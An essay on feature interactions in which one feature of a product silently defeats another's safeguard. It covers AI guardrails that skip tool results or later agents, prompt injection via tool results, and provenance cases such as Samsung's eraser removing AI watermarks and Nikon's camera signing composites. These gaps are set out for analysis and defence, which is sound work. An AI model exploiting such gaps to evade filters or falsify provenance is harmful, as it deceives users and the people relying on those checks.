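# When one feature of an AI product defeats another feature's safeguard

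## What it means for one feature to defeat another's safeguard

An AI product like ChatGPT combines many features, which are capabilities added to the product's core, such as web search, an image eraser or a link to the user's mailbox. It also contains safeguards, which are parts meant to prevent a stated harm, such as a filter, a label, a permission or a refusal. Developers usually build and test features in isolation, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) observed in *Feature interaction*, a review of research on telephone services. When features run together, the product can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. Engineers call this a feature interaction, and telephone engineers have worked on the problem since the end of the 1980s. In some interactions, a feature that works exactly as designed cancels a safeguard elsewhere in the product.

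A parent uses call screening to block calls from the home line to a certain number. A friend of the child forwards their own line to that number. When the child dials the friend, the network forwards the call and connects the child to the person the parent wanted to block. Neither feature has malfunctioned. Screening compares the dialled number with the parent's list and finds no match, and forwarding sends the friend's calls where the friend asked. Pamela Zave (1995) asked in *Secrets of call forwarding* whether such a call should go through. The question was already familiar in the industry but still had no agreed answer.

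Swapping the order, so that the network works out the forwarding before it screens, does not fix the problem, as Bredereke (2002) shows in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*. Suppose a subscriber has blocked long-distance calls from his line, then visits a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards his calls there. With the order reversed, the network blocks every incoming call instead of forwarding it. This happens because the "called user" used to mean both the number someone dialled and the line that rang. Forwarding separated the two, but screening still relied on the old meaning. Bredereke proposes rebuilding every service that depends on the called user so that it takes forwarding into account.

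### The general form

In *Feature Interactions*, a set of lecture slides, Atlee, Beidu and colleagues (2013) write the general case as a short formula. With P for "property", it reads:

F₁ ⊨ P₁ and F₂ ⊨ P₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ P₁ ∧ P₂

Two features each have a property, meaning a statement that should stay true whatever the users do. Each feature satisfies its own property when it runs alone on the basic product, but a product that contains both features breaks at least one of the two properties.

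In the telephone example, P₁ could be "the home line never connects to the blocked number" and P₂ could be "every call to the friend's line reaches the number the friend chose". The child's call makes it impossible to satisfy both. Calder and colleagues point out that if the network refuses to forward the call, screening still works but forwarding fails. The formula identifies the conflict but doesn't determine which feature should give way.

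Whether the formula shows a violation also depends on how P₁ is worded. If P₁ is "no call dialled to the blocked number goes through", it holds even in the child's case, so the formula shows no violation. The violation appears only when P₁ describes the outcome the parent cares about. A test of the screening feature against its own specification would therefore pass both before and after forwarding is added.

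One feature can also defeat another's safeguard outside telephony, sometimes causing physical harm. Atlee and colleagues cite the 2010 Toyota Prius, which had a hybrid brake system that recovered energy and an anti-lock system that kept the car steerable in a panic stop. After the anti-lock system engaged, braking force fell and the car needed more distance to stop. They count 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

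### Where the safeguards sit in an AI product

An AI product is built around a model that reads a request and produces a reply. The model can call tools, which are functions such as search, code execution or sending email. Connectors let the model read or act in another service, such as a mailbox. Memory stores information from one conversation for use in later ones. A request, file or piece of data passes through a sequence of these components, called its route, and different features send it along different routes.

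The innermost safeguard is the trained refusal, the model's learned habit of declining harmful requests, which works only some of the time. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Content filters are separate programs or models that read inputs or outputs and block forbidden material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several in one product. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitor checks all the text and images that go in, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the filters together with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. With one of the two new image models, 1.09% of the prompts produced an unsafe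 picture that the filters would have let through. The company says the results apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the safeguard configurations it evaluated. In the formula's terms, this figure is evidence about F₁ and P₁, but adding an editing or sharing feature creates a new product that nobody has measured.

The same image product attaches two marks of origin, which show how a file was made. Content Credentials (C2PA) are signed data that record the file's source and edits. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible signal in the pixels. Unlike a filter, these marks protect people who see the image later, often in someone else's software.

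Permissions, sandboxes and account settings are also safeguards. Permissions determine who may read a file and which actions a connector may take. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep code away from other data and the network. Account settings hold choices such as privacy options and age limits. The company can also apply stricter protection to particular accounts. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The same safeguard can act differently depending on how a task is run. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or of the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action, while a task that runs through the programming interface stops.

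Each of these protections relies on something that another feature can change.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What has to stay true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Inside the model | The request still resembles what the model learned to refuse |
| Content filter | Before or after the model | Harmful material passes the point where the filter reads |
| Permission | At a file, mailbox or action | No other feature hands over the same data |
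| Sandbox | Around code that the model runs | The code has no other way out |
| Mark of origin | In or attached to a file | Later software keeps the mark intact |
| Account setting | In the user's account | Every relevant feature consults the setting |

Product teams rarely have a reason to write down the assumptions in the right-hand column while they remain true. Bredereke names such undocumented assumptions, which a new service can invalidate, as one of the main causes of interaction problems in telephone networks.

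### Why the failure is silent

A safeguard fails silently when neither the user nor the company gets an error, warning or log entry showing that the protection has lapsed. In the telephone case, as Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec explain in *Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, a study of internet telephony, the child's call never triggers the screening feature because the dialled number is not on the list. Since the feature did not act, there is no failure to record.

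Records can also exist but be misleading. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a call from Alice to Bob, whose line forwards to Carol. Carol has blocked Alice, but the forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is considered responsible for that leg of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks Bob's number and lets the call through. A log of her incoming calls would show an ordinary call from Bob.

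Some interactions are easier to notice. In another of Zave's examples, Carol has switched on Do Not Disturb, but a forwarded call bypasses it and her phone rings, so she knows at once. The parent in the screening case is not on the call and has no such signal.

Safeguards that work by exclusion are especially likely to fail unnoticed. A gap in a list of forbidden things lets through something that should be blocked, and ordinary use continues, whereas a gap in a list of permitted things keeps out someone who should get in, and that person complains. Content filters and trained refusals mostly work by exclusion.

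### Jailbreaks, bugs and disclosed trade-offs

The formula suggests a rough way to tell a feature interaction from similar failures, which is to remove the other feature and check whether the safeguard holds. If it does, the combination caused the failure.

A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to break a rule, and it can succeed against a model with no other feature present. One feature can defeat another's safeguard with or without bad intent from the user, so intent doesn't distinguish this from a jailbreak. The child in the telephone case may know what the forwarding does, but the call would also go through for someone who dialled the friend innocently.

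An ordinary bug is a fault inside one component. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on what counts as a feature interaction, gives the example of a small program that compares connections in a network and offers several options. With one selection of options, the program runs but fails its test because of a wrong comparison in the base code. The failure looks like a clash between options, but the slides do not class it as an interaction.

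A disclosed trade-off is a gap that the company chose and told its users about. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents an optional setting for people who will give up some functions for stricter protection of their data. Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not change memory, file uploads or network access in Codex. Someone who switches it on and then works in Codex has less protection than the name might suggest, but OpenAI has disclosed the gap. A later warning can also turn an interaction between features into a disclosed trade-off. For example, cruise control and traction control can together cause what feels like sudden acceleration on a slippery road, and the resolution that Atlee and colleagues list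 is to advise drivers not to use cruise control there.

Prompt injection is hard to classify. In this attack, an AI reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Like a jailbreak, it relies on crafted text, but it can leak private data only if the product has features that read outside material and send information out. Lockdown Mode restricts the sending, and OpenAI states that hidden instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored web page.

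Bugs are also hard to separate from feature interactions. Call screening that checks only the dialled number was correct until another team added call forwarding, and an engineer could fairly call it defective from then on. This is difficult to manage in practice because the team that added forwarding may never have opened the screening code.

OpenAI's programmes for outside reports have similarly unclear boundaries. Its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays people who find safety problems, excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of harmful actions by agents. If users can reach data or functions beyond their permissions, the case goes to a separate security programme. Teams from both programmes review submissions, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. A report that a new feature bypasses a privacy setting could plausibly belong to either programme.

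Disclosure comes in degrees. OpenAI warns that some risk may remain under Lockdown Mode through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". The warning is candid, but users cannot weigh a combination that nobody has identified, so a failure caused by one is still better classed as an interaction than as a trade-off.

### Wanted interactions, and whose goal counts

Zave complains that most of the literature treats every feature interaction as bad, when some are useful and the line between good and bad is often subjective. Replacing the caller's number let Alice past Carol's block, but the same operation lets a physician call patients from home under a professional number. This keeps the home number private and routes any return call to wherever the physician is at the time. Many safeguards are themselves wanted interactions, such as Lockdown Mode, which is designed to override other features.

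With call forwarding, the verdict can depend on circumstances even when the settings are identical. Alice's line forwards to Bob's, and Bob's forwards to Carol's. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is working at Carol's phone, a call for Alice should follow him there. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is away and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Alice is sitting beside it.

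The parent's block has the same ambiguity. Zave writes that if the aim was only to prevent large bills, the forwarded call would seem acceptable, since the friend's parents would pay for it. She doubts that responsible parents want screening to work that way, and concludes that the network should block the call if the screened number appears anywhere on its route. That seems right for a feature built on distrust, but it is still a judgement about purpose, which the software cannot make unless somebody has stated what harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

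### Checking every access, and four ways to fail

Zave's answer for call screening matches complete mediation, a principle of computer security since 1975, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authorization may have changed since.

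Features in AI products defeat safeguards through four main mechanisms, and complete mediation helps with some more than others. It applies most directly when a filter or age limit checks one route through the product and a feature opens another route without that check, as forwarding did for the child.

In other cases, one feature labels a file and another edits or converts it, which leaves the label missing or wrong. Carol's blocking feature had this problem when forwarding overwrote Alice's number. Checking every call would not have helped her, because the check did run, but the number it needed was gone.

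Search results, tools or stored memories sometimes shift the model's behaviour by changing its input, which weakens a refusal that held in plain conversation. A trained refusal is not guaranteed to hold when other features are in use, even if the same model handles every request. Telephone screening is different because a list of numbers gives the same result whatever else the caller has been doing.

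In the remaining mechanism, a user restricts or deletes something, but another feature still copies, previews or fetches it. Zave gives an early example from email. Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address. He turns on an automatic reply when he goes on holiday. When Alice next writes to him through the remailer, the reply goes straight back from his real address, and she learns who he is.

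## How editing tools remove or falsify marks of origin

Because editing features change files, they can remove a mark of origin or leave a false one. A false mark is usually worse, because people tend to trust a mark they see but learn little from a missing one.

### What editing does to each kind of mark

A visible logo is part of the picture, usually in a corner. People can read it without special software, and a screenshot copies it, but cropping out the corner removes it.

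Content Credentials are a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, and signs it along with the record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that re-saving or converting a file breaks the match with the hash even when the picture looks identical. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing and screenshots among the ways the record can be lost. Editing software that supports Content Credentials can prevent the loss by adding the edit to the record and signing the new version.

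The signature can also fail verification even if nobody has changed the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the C2PA standard, shows an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

A hidden signal such as SynthID doesn't depend on exact bytes, so it survives most everyday handling. Nemecek and colleagues put Pixel Seal, an invisible mark developed by Meta, into 500 AI-generated pictures. Their detector still found it in every picture after compression, after a 10% crop and after a simulated screenshot. AI editing is a harder test because the editor draws new pixels, sometimes for the whole picture.

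| What the user does | Visible logo | Signed data | Hidden signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the picture | Disappears if it was in the part cut off | Breaks unless the editor signs the new version | Usually survives a small crop |
| Erases an object | Disappears if the user erases the logo | Breaks unless the editor signs the new version | Depends on how much of the picture changes |
| Re-saves or converts the file | Stays | Breaks unless the software signs the new version | Usually survives |
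| Takes a screenshot | Stays if it is in the frame | Missing from the new file | Usually survives |
| Regenerates the picture with AI | The editor may redraw it or drop it | Missing unless the editor signs the result | Ranges from almost always surviving to mostly lost |

### Samsung's two erasers

In January 2024 Samsung presented the Galaxy S24, a phone with an AI feature called Generative Edit that can move objects and fill in backgrounds. The phone added a small logo to the bottom left corner of pictures edited this way. Before the phone went on sale, testers found that its own photo editor could remove the logo.

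In the Tom's Guide article *Samsung Galaxy S24's AI photo watermark feature has a glaring flaw*, the writer gave a selfie a new AI background, and the phone added a watermark. Object Eraser, an older tool in the same editor, removed the watermark as it would any other unwanted object. The newer AI eraser also redrew that part of the picture, but the phone then added the watermark again.

Samsung did not immediately answer questions from Gizmodo, which had seen the same problem, so the reason for leaving out the older tool, Object Eraser, is partly guesswork. Tom's Guide assumed it was left out because it predated the stamp. Object Eraser had been on Samsung phones since a software update in 2021, whereas the stamp arrived with the new Galaxy AI features. Samsung's small print supports this explanation, since it says that the phone adds the stamp when it saves the output of Generative Edit.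 Object Eraser was not part of Generative Edit, so it had no instructions to add or preserve a stamp.

Here too, whether the safeguard failed depends on how it is worded. If the rule is that every picture saved from Generative Edit gets a stamp, the phone followed it throughout. But a buyer would probably have assumed that AI-edited pictures carry a stamp when they leave the phone, and the phone broke that rule.

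Gizmodo's results were less consistent. Some pictures came out of the object eraser without a stamp, while others, including an AI-modified wallpaper, had one. Gizmodo treated the eraser as a single tool, so it may have used both erasers without realising.

The phone's gallery app still showed a "Modified with Generative edit" badge after the stamp was gone, and the tester could not remove it. But when he opened the pictures on a laptop, he found no clear tag that distinguished the AI-edited one. The badge was visible on the phone of the person who had made the edit and already knew about it.

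Tom's Guide recommended re-applying the stamp after every edit. Judging by the badge, the phone already kept a record of which pictures needed it. The editor could have used that record to restore the stamp each time it saved an edited picture, even a cropped one.

Samsung took a different approach about two years later. In October 2025, Android Central's *Samsung's upcoming One UI 8.5 update is streamlining its best photo trick* reported on leaked recordings that showed Object Eraser merged into Generative Edit. The article presented the merger as a convenience and didn't mention the watermark. According to SamMobile, the update shipped in early 2026 with an AI eraser inside Photo Assist, the phone's set of AI editing functions. Samsung's support page, *Use AI editing tools in Gallery on your Galaxy phone or tablet*, states that AI-generated images will carry a Galaxy AI watermark.

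Some users noticed the change because they had been using the old eraser to remove the text that marks a picture as AI-edited. On a Samsung forum, Gagan0110 (2025) asked for the old eraser back because it was "useful for removing the text".

The old tool, Object Eraser, is still available. In *Object Eraser in Photos*, Just_horace (2026) asked where it had gone. A Samsung moderator pointed to the AI eraser, but other members had found a setting that restores Object Eraser. Samsung's guide, *How to remove unwanted objects from photos on a Galaxy phone*, still described it as a built-in tool in June 2026. The restored version may behave differently. In *Object Eraser removed*, a thread started by KiranKing (2026), one member complained that it now adds an AI watermark.

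Samsung has therefore steered most people towards an eraser that labels its output. The optional eraser may still be able to remove a label silently, since the only evidence that it can't is a single forum comment. Merging the erasers also doesn't stop people from cropping the image, which removed the original stamp just as easily.

### The photo that Nikon's camera signed but did not take

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera. After the update, photographers could load a digital certificate from Nikon's online service, Imaging Cloud, and the camera would then attach signed Content Credentials to its photos. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the Content Credentials standard, compares these certificates to the ones that secure websites. Nikon (2025) said the signature would let users prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera, and aimed the service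 at media organisations and others who need trustworthy images.

The Z6III also has a multiple-exposure mode that blends several shots into one picture. The first shot can be a raw file already on the memory card, and the camera did not require that file to be its own. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had two Z6IIIs, only one of which had a certificate. He used that camera to make a blend whose visible content came entirely from the other one, and it signed the blend as its own photo. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the picture was accepted by the verification site of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials.

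The camera's multiple-exposure mode blended the frames it was given, and its signing function signed the resulting file, all without Horshack breaking any cryptography. The signature correctly showed that the camera had produced the file, but viewers would have wrongly understood it to mean that the camera had photographed the scene.

Nikon Rumors published Horshack's report in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) on 3 September, a week after the release. Nikon confirmed the problem the next day and suspended the service. Later that month, Horshack got his camera to sign a wholly AI-generated image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an aeroplane. Nikon then told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, and Nikon said their pictures could no longer count as proof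 of provenance.

Nikon had considered some combinations of features beforehand. According to footnotes in its announcement, the camera adds no provenance data to pictures edited in the camera, and the signing function restricts some kinds of shooting. Nikon probably overlooked multiple exposure because it looks like shooting, even though it can take in outside material as an editing tool does.

PetaPixel suggested that the multiple-exposure mode should refuse files without credentials. Horshack proposed instead that the camera should never sign a multiple exposure. His version is simpler and would take little away from users, since few need cryptographic proof for a deliberate composite. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Nikon has also been developing a hidden watermark with the news agency AFP. The watermark would not have prevented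 this failure if the camera had added it to the finished blend along with the signature.

Nikon's service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The next firmware, version 2.01, arrived in October 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists several photographic fixes but nothing about authenticity.

### Why some sites still accepted the signature

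Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing files. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that these cameras lost the certificate only when they next connected to Imaging Cloud.

Revoking the certificates was supposed to invalidate those files too. The issuer records that a certificate is no longer good, but the signed picture stays the same, so verification software has to look up the record. PetaPixel reported that the standard's development kit contained code for the lookup but that the available tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed, as they should have. He asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to turn the check on for everyone.

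The problem outlasted 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues submitted the pug image to two verification tools that had passed C2PA's certification programme. Adobe's Inspect showed the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit showed it as invalid, but neither mentioned that the certificate had been revoked. (The team dates the revocation to November 2025, although Horshack's forced checks were already failing in September.)

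C2PA made the revocation lookup optional to protect viewers' privacy, which weakened the protection against false signatures. The only lookup method it permits, asking an online service about a particular certificate, can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids those lists.

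C2PA's security guidance says that signed records can validate indefinitely, even if someone later revokes the credentials behind them, which adds to the confusion. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site uses an older list of trusted certificates, frozen since January 2026. The Initiative says that anything signed while a certificate was valid still counts as valid under that list.

This makes sense for a stolen key, because the photos its owner signed before the theft are still genuine. But nobody stole Nikon's keys. From the day the feature launched, any Z6III with a certificate could sign a false picture, so the date of a signature can't be used to decide whether to trust it.

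### False details under a valid signature

A signed record can also mislead when the camera has photographed the scene itself. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The standard allows this so that people can remove private details, such as where they live, without invalidating the rest of the record. But this also lets someone substitute a false location. Golaszewski and colleagues did so, and a certified verification tool displayed it without a warning.

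The team proposes handling such removals with additional signatures, so that a legitimate deletion would leave a trace and a substitution would fail. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the specification incorporated some of these suggestions, but the April version addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

Signed data and hidden signals can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues signed their 500 AI-generated pictures, each with an invisible mark identifying it as synthetic, with a record that mentioned only an ordinary edit. The signature passed its check and the detector found the AI mark, so both checks worked correctly but their results conflicted. The specification allows this because it doesn't require the signer to disclose that AI made the picture. Nemecek and colleagues used their own certificate, so the experiment shows what the specification permits,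 not how often real products do it.

Software can catch the contradiction by reading both marks and comparing them. This joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test files, including those that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed service that ran such a check. That May, OpenAI previewed a public tool that looks for both Content Credentials and SynthID in an uploaded image. The tool puts the two results side by side, but it covers only content from OpenAI's own products.

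### How well hidden signals survive AI editing

Researchers usually measure how well marks survive editing by the detection rate, the share of marked pictures in which the detector still finds the mark. This rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked pictures the same detector wrongly flags, because a detector that flagged every picture would have a perfect detection rate.

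In studies from 2026, the survival of marks after editing ranged from almost complete to almost none. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight marks that developers embed in the random noise from which an image generator starts, or in a reconstruction of that noise. They edited the marked images with five tools, using ordinary requests such as swapping an object or changing the style. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, tested other marks with FLUX.1 Kontext, a large editor that follows written instructions. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) tests another design on edits in which Qwen-Image-Edit replaces the main subject, scene or action.

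| Test | Marks | Editor | Detected after one edit | False-alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Cho | Tree-Ring | Five research editors | 63–80% | 1% |
| Lee and Cho | Seven other marks | The same five | 99–100% | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues | VINE, TrustMark, SleeperMark | FLUX.1 Kontext | 16–75% | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same three | FLUX.1 Kontext, retrained to keep marks | 97.8–100% | 1% |
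| *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* | The paper's own design | Qwen-Image-Edit | 22–26% of those detected before | 20% |

The 22–26% detection rate for edited pictures in the last row is close to what false alarms alone would produce, because the detector was set to flag 20% of unmarked pictures. In a separate test, the same design survived 94.7% of the time when the edit only cleaned up the background. Survival evidently depends heavily on how much of the picture an edit replaces.

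Whether a mark survives editing depends on the editor as well as the mark. Wu and colleagues found SleeperMark in 99.9% of church pictures edited with an older program, DiffusionCLIP, but in only 33.9% of those edited with FLUX.1 Kontext. A developer who had tested the mark with DiffusionCLIP would have had good reason to think it safe. A company that replaces its editing model therefore has to measure again how often its mark survives.

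Lee and Cho also found that a perfect detection rate can hide damage. They measured how far the detector's scores for marked pictures stand apart from its scores for unmarked ones:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(½(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores of marked and unmarked pictures, and σ₁ and σ₀ measure how widely the scores vary. After a single edit, the six marks for which this measure was informative kept only 56–70% of their original separation, although most still had detection rates at or near 100%. Tree-Ring, the weakest design under repeated edits, fell from 98% detection before editing to 6% after five edits in a row, while five other marks stayed at 100%.

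Ordinary handling after an edit makes the marks even harder to detect. When Lee and Cho applied changes such as compression, blur or altered brightness to the edited pictures, average detection of Tree-Ring dropped to 36–47%. Detection of ZoDiac and PRC, two marks that had survived editing almost intact, fell to 80–93%. A company that tests its editor and its export compression separately would miss this combined loss.

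A better detector cannot always recover a lost mark. If a mark carries B random bits, and the edited picture still contains I bits of information about them, the chance of misreading the message has a lower limit:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/B

If only 9 bits of information remain from a 100-bit mark, any decoder will get the message wrong at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues retrained a decoder on up to 3,200 edited pictures and still could not recover the missing marks, which suggests that the editing tool had destroyed the information.

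Changing the editor worked better. FLUX.1 Kontext was retrained with one penalty for departing from its original edit and another for damaging the mark. The adjustments act only in the last 6 of the editor's 28 steps, after it has settled the picture's layout. Detection rose to nearly 100%, the edits stayed close to the original editor's, and unmarked pictures rarely acquired a mark. Training requires access to the mark's decoder, so a company could easily use the method for its own mark but would need a rival's cooperation to protect the rival's.

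The most informative test would run a company's commercial editor on pictures that carry the same company's mark and count how many marks survive. No such test of Google's, OpenAI's or Adobe's products appears to be public. The studies above show that ordinary editing can erase a hidden signal, but their figures can't be treated as failure rates for SynthID because the marks and editors come mostly from research groups or from different developers.

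Asking a company's chatbot to recognise the company's own AI-generated pictures is a poor way to check whether a watermark has survived. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, used Gemini to detect Gemini's images. Gemini recognised 90% of pictures that carried only the SynthID watermark, and 100% of those from which the researchers had removed both SynthID and the visible logo, so it was evidently picking up other traces of AI generation.

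### What Google, OpenAI and Adobe attach to files

A company can avoid depending on the old mark by adding a new one after each edit. Google appears to do this. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a study of how to detect edited images, notes that pictures edited with Google's Nano Banana model carry SynthID. Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a mark that software adds to finished pictures from any image model, so Google can apply it to an editor's output whatever happened to the input. A new mark does not restore information recorded in another company's mark, such as which product first made the picture.

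Images from Gemini's website also carry a visible logo. Cropping removes the logo and leaves the invisible SynthID watermark, so someone with a detector can still identify the picture as AI-generated, but an ordinary viewer sees no mark.

The marks OpenAI adds depend on the type of file. According to the company, supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API carry both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to images its tools edit as well as those they create. Audio has only a hidden watermark, and exported PDFs have only signed data. Converting a PDF to another format could therefore remove its only listed mark, whereas an image that lost its Content Credentials would still have SynthID. ChatGPT's text carries a hidden mark only in the EU, though developers elsewhere can switch one on.

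OpenAI discloses this trade-off only vaguely, warning that coverage may vary by product, model, "export path" and file type. Someone who saves the same picture in two ways can't tell from the warning which copy will keep both marks. According to OpenAI, its public checker detects a file's history only if a supported signal remains, so it can't distinguish a file that has lost its marks from one that never had any.

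Adobe relies on the signed record. Photoshop supports Content Credentials, so it can add an edit to a picture's history where other software would break the signature. The contradictory files made by Nemecek and colleagues show that the record is only as informative as the statements the signing software includes.

### Whether marks were ever meant to resist removal

Defenders can object that nobody designed these systems to stop a determined person, which is largely true of logos and hidden signals. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible marks. Gizmodo similarly noted that a Samsung user who could no longer erase the stamp with the phone could use another company's app.

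The objection doesn't cover marks lost through ordinary editing. Lee and Cho's editors destroyed some marks when asked only for a new style or background. Someone who crops a Galaxy photo to improve its composition may cut off the stamp in the corner without noticing. Such users are not attackers, so the mark could have worked for them had they not removed it by accident. Companies can also do much more about their own tools than about outside attacks. They choose which tools to ship and can test each one on marked files, and Wu and colleagues have shown that retraining an editor can prevent most of the loss.

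Samsung's Object Eraser lies in between, because users had to choose to erase the logo, but doing so took no skill or outside software. Gagan0110, who missed the old eraser, asked the manufacturer for a convenient way to remove a label, which a determined attacker would be unlikely to do. Removing an easy option won't stop everyone, but it will probably stop many people who wouldn't bother to look for another.

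The objection fails for Nikon because a cryptographic signature is meant to resist deliberate falsification, and Nikon offered its signature as proof that a photo came from its camera. The failure could also happen without bad intent. A photographer who blended in an old frame from another camera for artistic effect would have received the same signature for the whole picture.

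## Filters and age limits that cover only some routes through a product

Unlike a mark of origin, which travels with its file, a content filter checks only what passes through the part of the product where it is installed. It misses anything that takes another route, as the parent's call screening missed the forwarded call. Age limits fail in a similar way when a company applies them to an account or an app but people can reach the same model by other means.

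### One request through a product with tools

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find last month's customer complaints and make a poster about them for a team meeting. The model doesn't have the complaints, so it writes search terms and sends them to a tool that searches the customer database. The database returns records with names, phone numbers and the customers' own words. The model then writes a description of the poster and sends it to an image generator, which is a second model. The employee gets the poster and a line of text saying it is ready.

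The company has put a text filter at each end of the conversation.

| Step | What passes | Does either filter read it? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Make a poster of last month's complaints" | Yes |
| First tool call | Search terms written by the model | No |
| Tool result | Customer records | No |
| Second tool call | The description of the poster | No |
| Image generator's result | The picture | Only if the last filter also reads pictures |
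| Final text | "Your poster is ready" | Yes |

A customer's phone number or a racist remark from a complaint could appear on the poster even though both filters ran and correctly flagged nothing. A filter that checks finished images, like the one in OpenAI's image product, would catch some of this material.

A check on the reply would not be enough for an assistant that can act, because it comes too late if the assistant emails the poster to all staff before replying. The tool result also allows prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a complaint reaches the model without passing through the filter on the employee's messages. The model's trained refusal still applies at that step, although tool results can weaken it.

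### Which steps the suppliers' filters read

Companies that sell access to models also offer filters for them, usually called guardrails. Their documentation lists steps that the filters skip, so developers who read it know about this trade-off. People who use the finished product have little reason to read it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its own and other companies' models on a service called Bedrock, and developers send conversations to those models through an interface called Converse. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, as it stood on 8 November 2026, a guardrail checks prompts and model responses but not tool definitions, the arguments the model writes for a tool, or the results the tool returns. This exclusion applies to every kind of filter AWS lists, so the filter that detects prompt attacks doesn't check the material most likely to contain a stranger's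 instructions.

Converse puts tool results in a separate field, which the guardrail skips. This is easy to miss because a tool result goes back to the model as part of the next message, and a developer might expect the guardrail to read it then. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a post on AWS's security blog, encourages that expectation by describing a check on every call to the model.

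Developers can also mark part of a message for checking, such as the user's latest question. The guardrail then generally skips the unmarked parts, although a word filter may still check them. So a developer who marks the newest message to make sure it is checked may switch off the checks on everything else. In AWS's worked example, the report returned with the answer shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters. Products rarely record how much a safeguard skipped, and this count appears only if the developer has turned on tracing, a detailed log of what the guardrail did.

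If the second model ran on Bedrock, Bedrock's guardrails would not cover the poster's last step. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* (as of 13 October 2026) states that image generation models don't support guardrails.

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a kit for building agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and often pass work to one another. As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warned that guardrails attached to an agent cover only part of a workflow. In a chain of agents, they check only the first agent's input and the output of the agent that writes the final answer.

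A shop might have a refund agent whose input guardrail rejects abusive claims. When the developer tests the refund agent alone, it is the first agent in the chain, and the guardrail works. Later the shop puts a reception agent in front to sort requests. The refund agent is now second, so its input guardrail no longer runs. Nobody has edited the refund agent, and its old tests still pass. Only the order of the agents has changed, which matches the general form of a feature interaction almost exactly.

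Tool guardrails in the same kit check calls to function tools, which the developer writes. As of 19 March 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version, stated that these guardrails did not cover tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. These built-in tools are among the most powerful an agent can have. Arcjet, which sells its own protection for agents, reported in August 2026 that developers could by then also guard tools from local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. The other exclusions remained.

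The excluded tools can still be supervised. For shell commands and other sensitive actions, OpenAI recommends having the agent pause until a person approves or rejects the call. This also works after one agent has handed over to another, when an input guardrail would not run. However, developers have to request approval for each tool.

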